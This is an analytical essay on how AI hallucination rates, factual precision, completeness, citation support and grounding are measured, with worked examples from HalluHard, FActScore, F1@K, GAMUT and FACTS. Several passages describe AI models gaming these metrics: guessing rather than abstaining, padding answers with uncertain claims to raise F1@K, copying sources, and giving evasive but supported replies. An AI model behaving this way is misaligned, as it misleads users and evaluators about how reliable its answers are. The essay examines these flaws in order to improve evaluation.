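where the sum is over the possible draft outcomes d. A study of reviewers usually estimates P(Z | D), which ignores the benchmark score. Using it in the formula is safe if the score says nothing more about the success of review once the draft's defects are known. But a high-scoring model might mostly omit cases, which a reviewer can easily overlook, while a low-scoring one mostly invents citations that any reviewer would catch. For example, suppose that each model drafts 100 memos:

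| | High-scoring model | Low-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 6 | 39 |
| Defects left after review | 4 | 1 |
| Defects predicted from the average catch rate | 1 | 4 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Anyone who applied that average to both models would pick the wrong one. A low hallucination rate could mislead a buyer in the same way if the remaining errors are the hardest to notice.

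Caban offers a simpler model, in which the validity of an evaluation is at most the product of the validity of its stages. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the evaluation keeps no more than 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% of it. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. It is a useful reminder that losses accumulate, but multiplication helps only if the stages form a chain. In the example of the omitted cases, multiplying 90% by 99% would suggest that 89% of the final memos were sound, when at most 80% were.

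### How far rates move between settings

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test that is closer to professional use than a list of short questions. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

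For law, research and medicine, the evaluators take up to five claims from each response. A judge searches the web, reads the full text of the cited source where it can, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For coding, the judge marks the whole response as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

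| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 has the lower average hallucination rate without web search, and Claude has the lower average with it. But a programmer using web search would still do better with GPT-5.2, while someone asking about medical guidelines would do much better with Claude. The averages also mix two units, since the coding rates are shares of responses and the others are shares of claims.

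Some of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Web search appears to raise GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law by 2.1 points, but if the roughly 1,500 claims in each condition were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the claims come from only 100 conversations, and a model can repeat its mistakes within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later.

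The contrast with older tests is much greater. Fan and colleagues note that, without web search, the GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with thinking averaged 64.8%. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because HalluHard counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The HalluHard result therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of the model's claims were false, but it would still be wrong to tell a hospital that the model hallucinates 1% of the time.

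Comparisons that change only one setting give better evidence of that setting's effect. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning effort to 25.7% with high effort, while the same kind of change made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5's rate. Hallucinations became more common in later turns on tasks that required citations, but less common in coding, where conversations usually narrowed to a specific problem.

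Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure ones. A low hallucination rate on a test of invented names, such as the HalluLens test, may therefore not hold for real topics that a model has barely encountered.

HalluHard's results may not carry over to real use either. Its users are simulated, and Caban cites research on a different test in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the user. Fan and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on only ten responses, all about research papers. The judge matched those labels on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source was correct and 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The tested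 models now have successors, so the rates are more useful as evidence of how much settings matter than as estimates for current products.

### A test on which a doctor looks worse than a chatbot

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), describes a study in which researchers involved a physician too late. They collected 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political consultant helped write the political questions and their answers, but the researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public resources before a physician answered them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered both sets.

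An automated system scored every answer, including the experts'. Its total hallucination score was

score = fact-like claims per 100 words − (references to evidence + two measures of language that marks a text as fictional)

None of the answers contained language marking them as fictional, so the score was simply claims minus references.

| | Expert | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10.71 − 1.54 ≈ 9.2 | 11.60 − 0.57 ≈ 11.0 |
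| Medicine | 14.93 − 0.00 ≈ 14.9 | 4.97 − 1.78 ≈ 3.2 |

A careless company could use these results to advertise that its medical chatbot hallucinates about a fifth as much as a board-certified physician. The results wouldn't support that claim, because the formula doesn't check whether statements are true. The physician's answers contained many factual statements and no references. He told the researchers that he would cite "med school" if he had to, but that doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients.

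Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must take part from the start. Their study doesn't isolate the effect of involving experts, because the two sets of questions differed in both subject and authorship, and the formula would have penalised uncited advice whoever wrote the questions. But a physician who had helped plan the test would probably have pointed out the problem before anyone collected answers. The political results didn't reveal it, because the expert scored better than the model there, as one would expect.

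### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Companies selling legal research tools have made stronger claims. According to Reynolds, one advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and others said their products avoided hallucination by relying on trusted content. The products search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. The companies inferred from this design that the answers were safe.

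In a preregistered study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues found that the companies had given no empirical evidence for these claims. Reynolds reports that in the study, tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. At a rate of 17%, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination if errors were independent.

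The advertised claim fails because it wasn't based on a measured rate, so even the first premise can't be assessed. Its wording can also confuse readers about what counts as a hallucination. A linked citation can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence next to it, and a company that counted only invented cases could call that sentence free of hallucination.

Fan and colleagues tested models on research questions and measured incorrect references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an incorrect reference for 7.0% of claims, down from 38.6% without it, but the source did not support 29.5% of claims. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Web search can therefore eliminate most incorrect references while leaving many claims unsupported.

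The third premise, that true-or-false scoring leaves out little that matters, is also wrong. The Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries, and a company could remove every false statement from its product's answers without making them more complete.

HalluHard, a later test, reuses 200 legal questions from Magesh and colleagues and adds 50 new ones. It tests general models rather than the legal products, so its hallucination rates of 33.0% and 35.6% with web search don't show whether those products have improved.

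### One in 100,000

In 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, which makes software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. The Attorney General alleged that its accuracy claims were misleading, which Pieces denied. The settlement doesn't establish the true rate, because it isn't a court's finding, but the amount of evidence needed to support such a claim can be calculated.

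Suppose that an evaluator checks n independent summaries and finds no severe hallucinations. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Summaries checked, with no severe errors | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
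| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

An evaluator would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support the advertised rate. If the evaluator found one severe error, the upper bound on the severe error rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of summaries checked, and supporting the same rate would take about 474,000 summaries.

Busy hospitals could produce 300,000 summaries, but somebody has to check them. To validate HalluHard's judge, people spent around ten hours checking about 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim. Even at five minutes per summary, which is optimistic for a document with many claims, one person would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000 summaries, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

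Like the first premise, the calculation assumes perfect labels. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the evaluator needs 600,000 summaries with no detected errors. An automatic judge would be faster, but one that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 sound summaries would raise about 100 false alarms for each real error at the advertised rate, and people would have to check every alarm. Counting only the errors that hospital staff report would take even less work, but it would understate the rate whenever staff were too busy to notice or report them.

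The second premise, that the rate reflects a stable tendency, requires the cases to be independent. If each patient contributed ten summaries, and an error in one usually appeared in the rest, 300,000 summaries might provide little more evidence than 30,000 independent ones. The unit of the rate also matters. If the advertised rate were per claim, and a summary contained 20 claims, about 1 summary in 5,000 would contain a severe error.

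Even a perfect sample would support the rate only for similar hospitals and records. The rate also excludes hallucinations that the company did not class as severe, which could be far more common.

### A percentage reduction

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor is more modest and rests on a measurement. The weakest step is inferring from that figure that the model is "more dependable", which requires both the fourth and fifth premises. An average improvement on the test prompts may not benefit everyone who relies on the model.

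An average hallucination rate can fall without falling in every domain. In HalluHard, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, but its coding rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. That rise could be chance. Still, a programmer who had read that web search halved the model's hallucinations would have expected about 13%. OpenAI's 52.5% figure covers medicine, law and finance together, so a lawyer can't tell how much of the improvement occurred in law.

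A claim about a hallucination rate should also include the date the figure was read. Fortune reports that OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on the afternoon of September 3, 2026, and had changed several of the evaluation figures by the following evening. Buyers who read the announcement a day apart could have quoted different results.

Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising documents, replaced its original dataset after models began to cluster at the top of the ranking. Rates from the old and new datasets aren't comparable, and neither are rates from the two versions of AA-Omniscience.

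### Rewriting a claim

Reynolds gives an invented example of how a law firm could get better evidence. An employment-law group in Ontario wants to use an assistant that searches a legal database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer then reviews line by line. The firm tests the assistant on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employer should give, each from a different client file.

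Before seeing any memo, two lawyers list the authorities each should cite. A memo is defective if it omits a listed authority, if a citation doesn't lead to a real source, or if a cited passage doesn't support the statement attached to it. The firm repeats the test with similar but irrelevant cases added to the search results. It decides in advance to accept a use only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and every citation in the final memos leads to a real source.

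| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on the final rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

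The firm doesn't need to know whether the underlying model reasons well about law in general, because it can use direct evidence from its own work instead of the longer argument from a benchmark. Reynolds calls this "replacement".

With these invented results, and an invented version number, a company could replace "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" with something like this:

> Assistant 3.1 drafted a memo for each of 200 client files on whether a termination clause was enforceable under Ontario law. A lawyer reviewed every memo line by line. Of the 200 memos, 38 (19%) were defective before review and one (0.5%) was defective afterward. A memo was defective if a cited source could not be found, a cited passage did not support the statement attached to it, or the memo omitted an authority that two lawyers had listed in advance. With 95% confidence, the rate after review is below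 2.35% for similar requests. These figures do not apply to other legal questions, other firms or later versions of the product or its database. The test did not measure breaches of confidentiality or harm to clients.

The rewritten claim includes the task, the model version, the denominator, the labelling rule, the uncertainty and the harms the test excluded. It also shows that the low final rate depends heavily on the lawyers, who corrected 37 of the 38 defective drafts. A firm that skips their review should expect about one memo in five to be defective.

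None of the 200 final memos on termination clauses contained a citation that led nowhere, but by the 3/n rule, the true rate of such citations could still be as high as 1.5%. The company therefore couldn't advertise that its product never produces them.

### The case for a simple number

A developer could object that few buyers would read the rewritten claim. Most have no time to compare sampling rules, and without a simple number they would rely on the brand or a polished demonstration. A solo lawyer can't test 400 requests, and a developer can't run a separate study for every customer. Regulators also encourage simple measures. Li and colleagues report that several European data protection authorities emphasise accuracy in their guidance on AI, and that Sweden's authority treats accuracy as a practical tool for reducing the risk of hallucination.

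HalluHard gives this objection some support. Across the 15 model configurations that Fan and colleagues tested without web search, hallucination rates in law had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those in medicine and 0.86 with those in coding. A buyer who knew only the legal rates could guess fairly well which models did better in medicine. The rates themselves were much less consistent across domains. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate, for example, was 33.5% in law and 74.0% in medicine.

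A simple number can be quite useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it is less useful for choosing between the best models, because the high correlations come partly from including much weaker ones. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped ranks when the evaluators turned on web search, which many buyers would use.

A hallucination rate can also do harm if it makes people less careful. Li and colleagues argue that more accurate systems can encourage false certainty and uncritical reliance, which they call the "accuracy paradox". Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 1,000 answers and its users catch 60% of them, leaving 16. A new version makes 20 errors, but the users have read about the improvement and now catch only 20% of them, which again leaves 16. If they caught fewer than that, more errors would get past them than before.

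Companies can still publish the number, but they should word it carefully. The company in the legal example could write on its front page, "In a test on termination clauses, 19% of drafts had a serious defect before a lawyer reviewed them," and link to the full statement. A busy buyer could read that in a few seconds and would know to check the drafts.

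## Measures of factual precision, completeness and source support

In Reynolds's example, the law firm could count missing authorities as defects because two lawyers had listed in advance what each memo should cite. Few buyers can do that for every task. Researchers have built more general measures of how many of an answer's claims are supported, how much of the needed information it contains, and whether its sources back it up. Each corrects some faults of a plain hallucination rate but retains others.

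### Checking one claim at a time

Long answers usually mix true and false statements. In 2023, a sentence in one of ChatGPT's short biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and in 40% of sentences some pieces were supported and others were not. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every one against a chosen source. If an answer has N atomic facts and the source supports S of them, its factual precision is

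P = S / N

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims per answer, leaving out answers in which the model abstained. It equals one minus a per-claim hallucination rate, if every unsupported claim counts as a hallucination. It distinguishes between partly supported answers, which a rate that passes or fails whole answers cannot do. An answer with two-thirds of its claims supported scores 67% and one with a tenth supported scores 10%, whereas a pass-or-fail rule would fail both.

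FActScore rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts are equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps all three. Because it counts all facts equally, it doesn't measure how serious an error is, which is also true of a plain hallucination rate.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the facts against Wikipedia. The last column of the table shows the score recalculated without the facts that the freelancers marked as irrelevant.

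| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore | Score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85% |

PerplexityAI, which searches the web, has the largest increase in score after the recalculation because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. More of its facts were irrelevant than unsupported, so reading its FActScore of 71.5% as a hallucination rate of 28.5% would misidentify its main problem.

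Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues built automatic versions of the check. The best came within two percentage points of the human score for each system. A close total does not show that individual facts were labelled correctly, since random labelling would have come within 7.5 points for InstructGPT, whose human score was close to 50%. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but its totals were further from the human scores for two of the three systems because it tended to mark unsupported facts as supported.

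### How splitting and searching change the score

A factual precision score depends on how a program splits the text into claims. SAFE, an automatic checker that Wei and colleagues built in 2024 for the LongFact test, split a statement about a museum on St Helena into four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If all four are supported and the answer's only other claim is false, precision is 80% when the statement counts as four claims and 50% when it counts as one.

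Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) reported this example in *VERISCORE* and proposed a different way of extracting claims. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it, and ignores opinions, fiction and advice. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. The restriction avoids penalising a model for writing a story, but it also excludes some of the most consequential content, such as the advice "You should stop taking the tablets".

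Some claims also lose meaning when a program splits them. One answer included the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory had solidified the reputation.

The evidence used to check claims affects the measured rate even more. VeriScore searches Google for each claim and compares the claim with up to ten results. Annotators who did this by hand for 320 claims found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Song and colleagues combine the last two groups as "unsupported". An evaluator could therefore use the same labels to report a hallucination rate of 45%, or of 2.8% by counting only the contradicted claims. The true share of false claims is probably somewhere between them.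 One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. A historian might be able to check this, but an annotator could not do so from a page of search results.

Two studies suggest how much precision scores can depend on the evidence used to check claims. Like the FActScore study, *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) checked biographies of the same 183 people against Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini had a precision of only 13.3%, compared with 58.3% for the older ChatGPT of 2023 in the FActScore study. The gap is better explained by the evidence, since biographies are unlikely to have become so much worse. *Beyond Precision* checked claims against a limited set of retrieved passages, while the freelancers in 2023 could search Wikipedia freely.

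*FactAlign* (2024) describes a more direct test that replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search. The number of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's count, but the correlation was only 0.82 for unsupported claims, which are the ones a hallucination rate counts.

Newer work has mostly made the procedure cheaper or the judge stronger. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on commercial models to evaluate 400 answers, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) introduces a faster version of their method. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes with the same evidence, but it can't determine whether a claim is true if the search results don't address it.

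### Counting what an answer leaves out

Precision does not measure omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision because it correctly describes how she lost her place in the succession after her father's annulment, but never explains how she regained it and became queen. A model could raise its precision further by writing only the two or three facts it rated most likely to be true.

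Wei and colleagues addressed this in the LongFact work with F1@K, which VeriScore also uses. K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full marks on completeness, or recall. For an answer with N claims, of which S are supported,

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is 0 if S is 0. The last formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low.

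Suppose that K is 20. An answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/20, or 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.40. An answer with 22 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is 0.95. The second answer scores far higher even though its hallucination rate is 9% and the first answer's is 0%. For a request such as "tell me about Mary I", most readers would probably also prefer the second answer.

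When S is no more than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (N + K)

This makes it easy to see how the score changes with K:

| K | 5 claims, all supported | 22 claims, 20 supported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

If somebody wants only five facts, the short answer is better. The score agrees only if the evaluator sets K at 5.

### Who chooses K

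On prompts from LongFact alone, evaluators have set K at 32, 64, 100 and 178. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the same comparison, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64. If its answers were all alike, each had about 39 supported claims. A buyer who wanted brief, accurate answers might have preferred Claude 3 Haiku. *FactAlign*, which set K at 100, also instructed the models to give as many details and examples as possible, so the prompt at least indicated that length would count.

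Song and colleagues set K, the standard of completeness, to the median number of claims in the models' answers on a topic. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, so two scores with the same name can have different standards. Under both definitions, a model's score depends on which other models are evaluated. Suppose that five models typically write 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 claims, all supported, so K is 12. If the evaluator replaces the model that writes 8 claims with one that writes 40, K rises to 20. The score of the model that writes 10 claims then falls from 0.91 to 0.67, although its answers have not changed.

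Jafari and colleagues object that a median cannot show how many facts a good answer needs, because that number depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. Song and colleagues concede that F1@K favours longer outputs. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while another averaged 16 sentences and scored 56.0. They attribute the difference in scores to length.

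F1@K can also reward guessing. When an answer has fewer than K supported claims, an extra claim with probability p of being supported raises the expected score if

(S + p) / (N + 1 + K) > S / (N + K)

which simplifies to p > S / (N + K), or half the current score. The five-claim answer scores 0.40 when K is 20, so its author gains by adding any claim with a better than 20% chance of being supported. If the author adds 15 guesses and five of them turn out to be supported, the score rises to 0.50, although half of the answer is now unsupported. A developer who trained a model to maximise F1@K could therefore make it less trustworthy while its score improved.

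### Listing the facts in advance

The alternative to counting facts is to say which ones an answer should contain. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of reference facts and measure how many of them the answer covers. A judge also rates each fact for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings combine into an importance score, and

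weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

If one reference fact has an importance of 1 and four others have 0.25 each, an answer that covers only the most important one has a recall of 20% without weights and 50% with them. Weighting facts by importance partly corrects the equal weighting in FActScore, though the weights themselves are generated by a language model.

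The six models in the study did better on important facts than on the full list. Jafari and colleagues also conclude that the models had higher precision than recall, but on LongFact the reverse was true for three of the six. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every reference fact, and GPT-4o mini made about five. The extra claims raised Gemini's recall only slightly above GPT-4o mini's (44.4% against 42.6%), while its precision was ten percentage points lower.

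*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) uses more elaborate lists. Its test, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses (for example, what a dish is and how to prepare it). Each question has a rubric that sorts the contents of a good answer into critical, valuable and background information. A rubric can require every item on a list, any two items from a list of seven, or the steps of a process in the right order. Fixed rules convert the rubric into yes-or-no checks, because judges apply simple checks more consistently than complicated ones.

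The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If m, h, o and c are the numbers of each, the score for one level of importance is

(m + 0.5h − 2c) / (m + h + o + 2c)

The final score gives critical information a weight of 0.6, valuable information 0.3 and background 0.1. An answer that meets six of the ten checks at one level and misses the other four scores 0.60 for that level, while one that meets eight and contradicts two scores only 0.33. If a model added a guess at one of the missing facts to the first answer, the guess would need about a 70% chance of being right to raise the expected score. GAMUT is therefore much harder to game by guessing than F1@K.

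However, the penalty covers only what the rubric mentions. If the rubric lists seven dishes that use an ingredient, naming an eighth doesn't change the score, presumably even if the eighth doesn't exist. An evaluator would also need to measure precision to catch invented dishes.

The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Chen and colleagues had also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft the questions and rubrics, which people then revised over several rounds. They report that the results hold when a different model acts as judge, but changing the judge doesn't test whether the rubrics favour the facts Gemini tends to mention.

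### Why support and truth come apart

All the measures of precision described so far check whether a source supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that evaluators should judge truth relative to a source that users consider reliable. Support and truth usually go together, but their data include claims of all four kinds:

| | The source supports it | The source does not support it |
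|---|---|---|
| **True** | Mary I became queen of England in July 1553. | Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. (Wikipedia mentions this in its article on *Românul* but not in its article on Arbore.) |
| **False** | The film *Kick* brought its director several awards for a debut. (Wikipedia's text agrees, but he won one.) | Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023. (Wikipedia gives November 2020.) |

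The Arbore example assumes that the evaluator checks only the article about him, as one annotator seems to have done. A measure of support penalises the claims about Arbore and Teixeira, and a measure of factual correctness penalises the claims about *Kick* and Teixeira. A company could reach a 100% support rate by having its model repeat a document word for word, including the document's mistakes.

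There is still a good case for measuring support. A reader can trace the error about *Kick* to its source and correct it, but has to take an unsupported claim about Arbore on trust, even though it is true. Being able to check claims may matter more than a small difference in accuracy to someone who must later justify a decision. This holds only if the reader can see the source and sometimes looks at it.

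### Attribution and citations

Rashkin and colleagues developed a stricter standard of support, attribution to identified sources. A statement meets it if a reader could truthfully repeat the statement after "According to this source". The source has to support every part of the statement, so an otherwise accurate sentence with one unsupported date fails, whereas FActScore would give it partial credit.

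When an answer contains citations, evaluators can calculate two rates:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose an answer has ten factual sentences and eight citations. Six citations fully support five of the sentences, one sentence has two citations that don't support it, and the other four sentences have no citations. Citation recall is 5/10, or 50%, and citation precision is 6/8, or 75%. If the developer deleted the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100% without any change to the claims. Recall would stay at 50%, which is why an evaluator needs both measures.

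These rates fall when a true sentence has an irrelevant link, a fault that a plain hallucination rate can't detect. They are also more informative than simply checking whether a sentence has a link. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so in 2023 readers could infer almost nothing about a sentence's reliability from the presence of a link.

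The easiest way for a system to score well on citation recall and precision is to copy. If it pastes sentences from a web page and links to the page, both scores will be nearly perfect, even if the page is wrong or has little to do with the question. Citation measures therefore need a separate check that the answer is useful.

### Staying within a supplied document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FACTS Grounding, a test from Google with 1,719 prompts. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. A response counts as accurate only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support.

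That rule alone would favour evasive answers. A model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. Judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request, and they count any that doesn't as inaccurate.

In the first version of the test, this check lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The check was probably too lenient. The published error rates imply that the three judges each missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate responses in a validation set. The panel disqualified a response only if all three judges rejected it, so together they must have missed at least 81%.

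Even among answers that pass this check, shorter ones keep an advantage, because every extra claim is another chance to fail the whole response.

Jacovi and colleagues used a panel of models as judges because a model may favour its own writing. They found that models rated their own responses about 3% higher than those of other models. The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score was the average of their verdicts.

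The wording of the judge's instructions had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on a whole response, it passed 94% of the ungrounded responses in a validation set. With a stricter prompt that made it label every sentence, it passed 32%, but it wrongly rejected 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%. This is fairly good evidence for checking long answers piece by piece, even when the final verdict covers the whole answer.

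The second version (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*) keeps the same prompts but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. It is one of four tests in a larger suite. Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, keeps part of each test private and runs the models itself, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers (Google DeepMind, 2025). The table shows results from December 2025 for seven of the 15 models, together with their accuracy on factual questions answered from memory.

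| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus answered far fewer questions correctly than o3 but were much better at keeping to a document. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' records would therefore learn little from the second column, which measures knowledge, while the first would be of little use to a student working without documents.

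The newer scores are lower than the first version's best score of 83.6%. Stricter judges are a more likely explanation than a decline in models' grounding, because the prompts are the same but the judges have changed.

### How closely the scores match human judgement

Cheng and colleagues tested the two new judges on 320 responses that people had already labelled. The published percentages make it possible to work out the counts:

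| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of 252 grounded responses | 210 | 183 |
| Passed, of 68 ungrounded responses | 35 | 22 |
| Share of all 320 passed | 77% | 64% |

People passed 79% of the responses, while the two judges, Gemini and GPT-5, passed 70% on average. Gemini missed about half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 missed about a third. GPT-5 also rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones. These were still the best results on the researchers' chosen measure, which gives equal weight to detecting grounded and ungrounded responses.

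If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a model that always kept to the document would score about 78%, and one that never did would score about 42%. A real improvement of ten points would then raise the score by less than four. The error rates can't be the same for every model, since o3 scored below 42% and failures to address the request are unlikely to explain such a low score. But the calculation suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% could be closer to the practical maximum than it looks, and that some differences between models reflect how the judges react to their style.

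The judge agreed with people somewhat better in another part of the suite, which marks answers about images against lists of essential facts. Its estimates of how many essential facts an answer covered had a rank correlation of 0.64 with people's, and its verdicts on whether an answer contained a contradiction were closer to theirs. This test also shows why one combined score can be unhelpful. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar overall accuracy (44% and 47%), which requires an answer to cover the essential facts and avoid contradictions. But GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (65% against 59%) and covered the essential facts less often (60% against 68%).

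Most of the people in these comparisons were not specialists. FACTS Grounding includes medical and legal documents, but its instructions to prompt writers excluded requests that needed expert knowledge. A good score is evidence that a model can report what a medical paper found without adding to it, but doctors would need to judge whether the summary kept the right findings.

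## Measures of calibration and selective answering

Measures of precision and source support give a lucky guess the same credit as an answer the model had good grounds for. They also don't show whether the model can tell the two apart, which matters to anyone deciding which answers to check. Researchers test this by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, which measures calibration, or by letting it decline questions and scoring its choices, which measures selective answering.

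### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models keep hallucinating partly because ordinary tests reward them for it. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, released an earlier version in 2025. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most influential tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
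2. Under that rule, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better whenever the guess is right.
3. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores on these tests.
4. Development therefore favours models that guess when they don't know.

The second premise is simple arithmetic. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and abstaining scores none. A model that guessed a date for each of 3,650 birthdays it didn't know would get about ten right and about 3,640 wrong. The wrong answers wouldn't lower its score.

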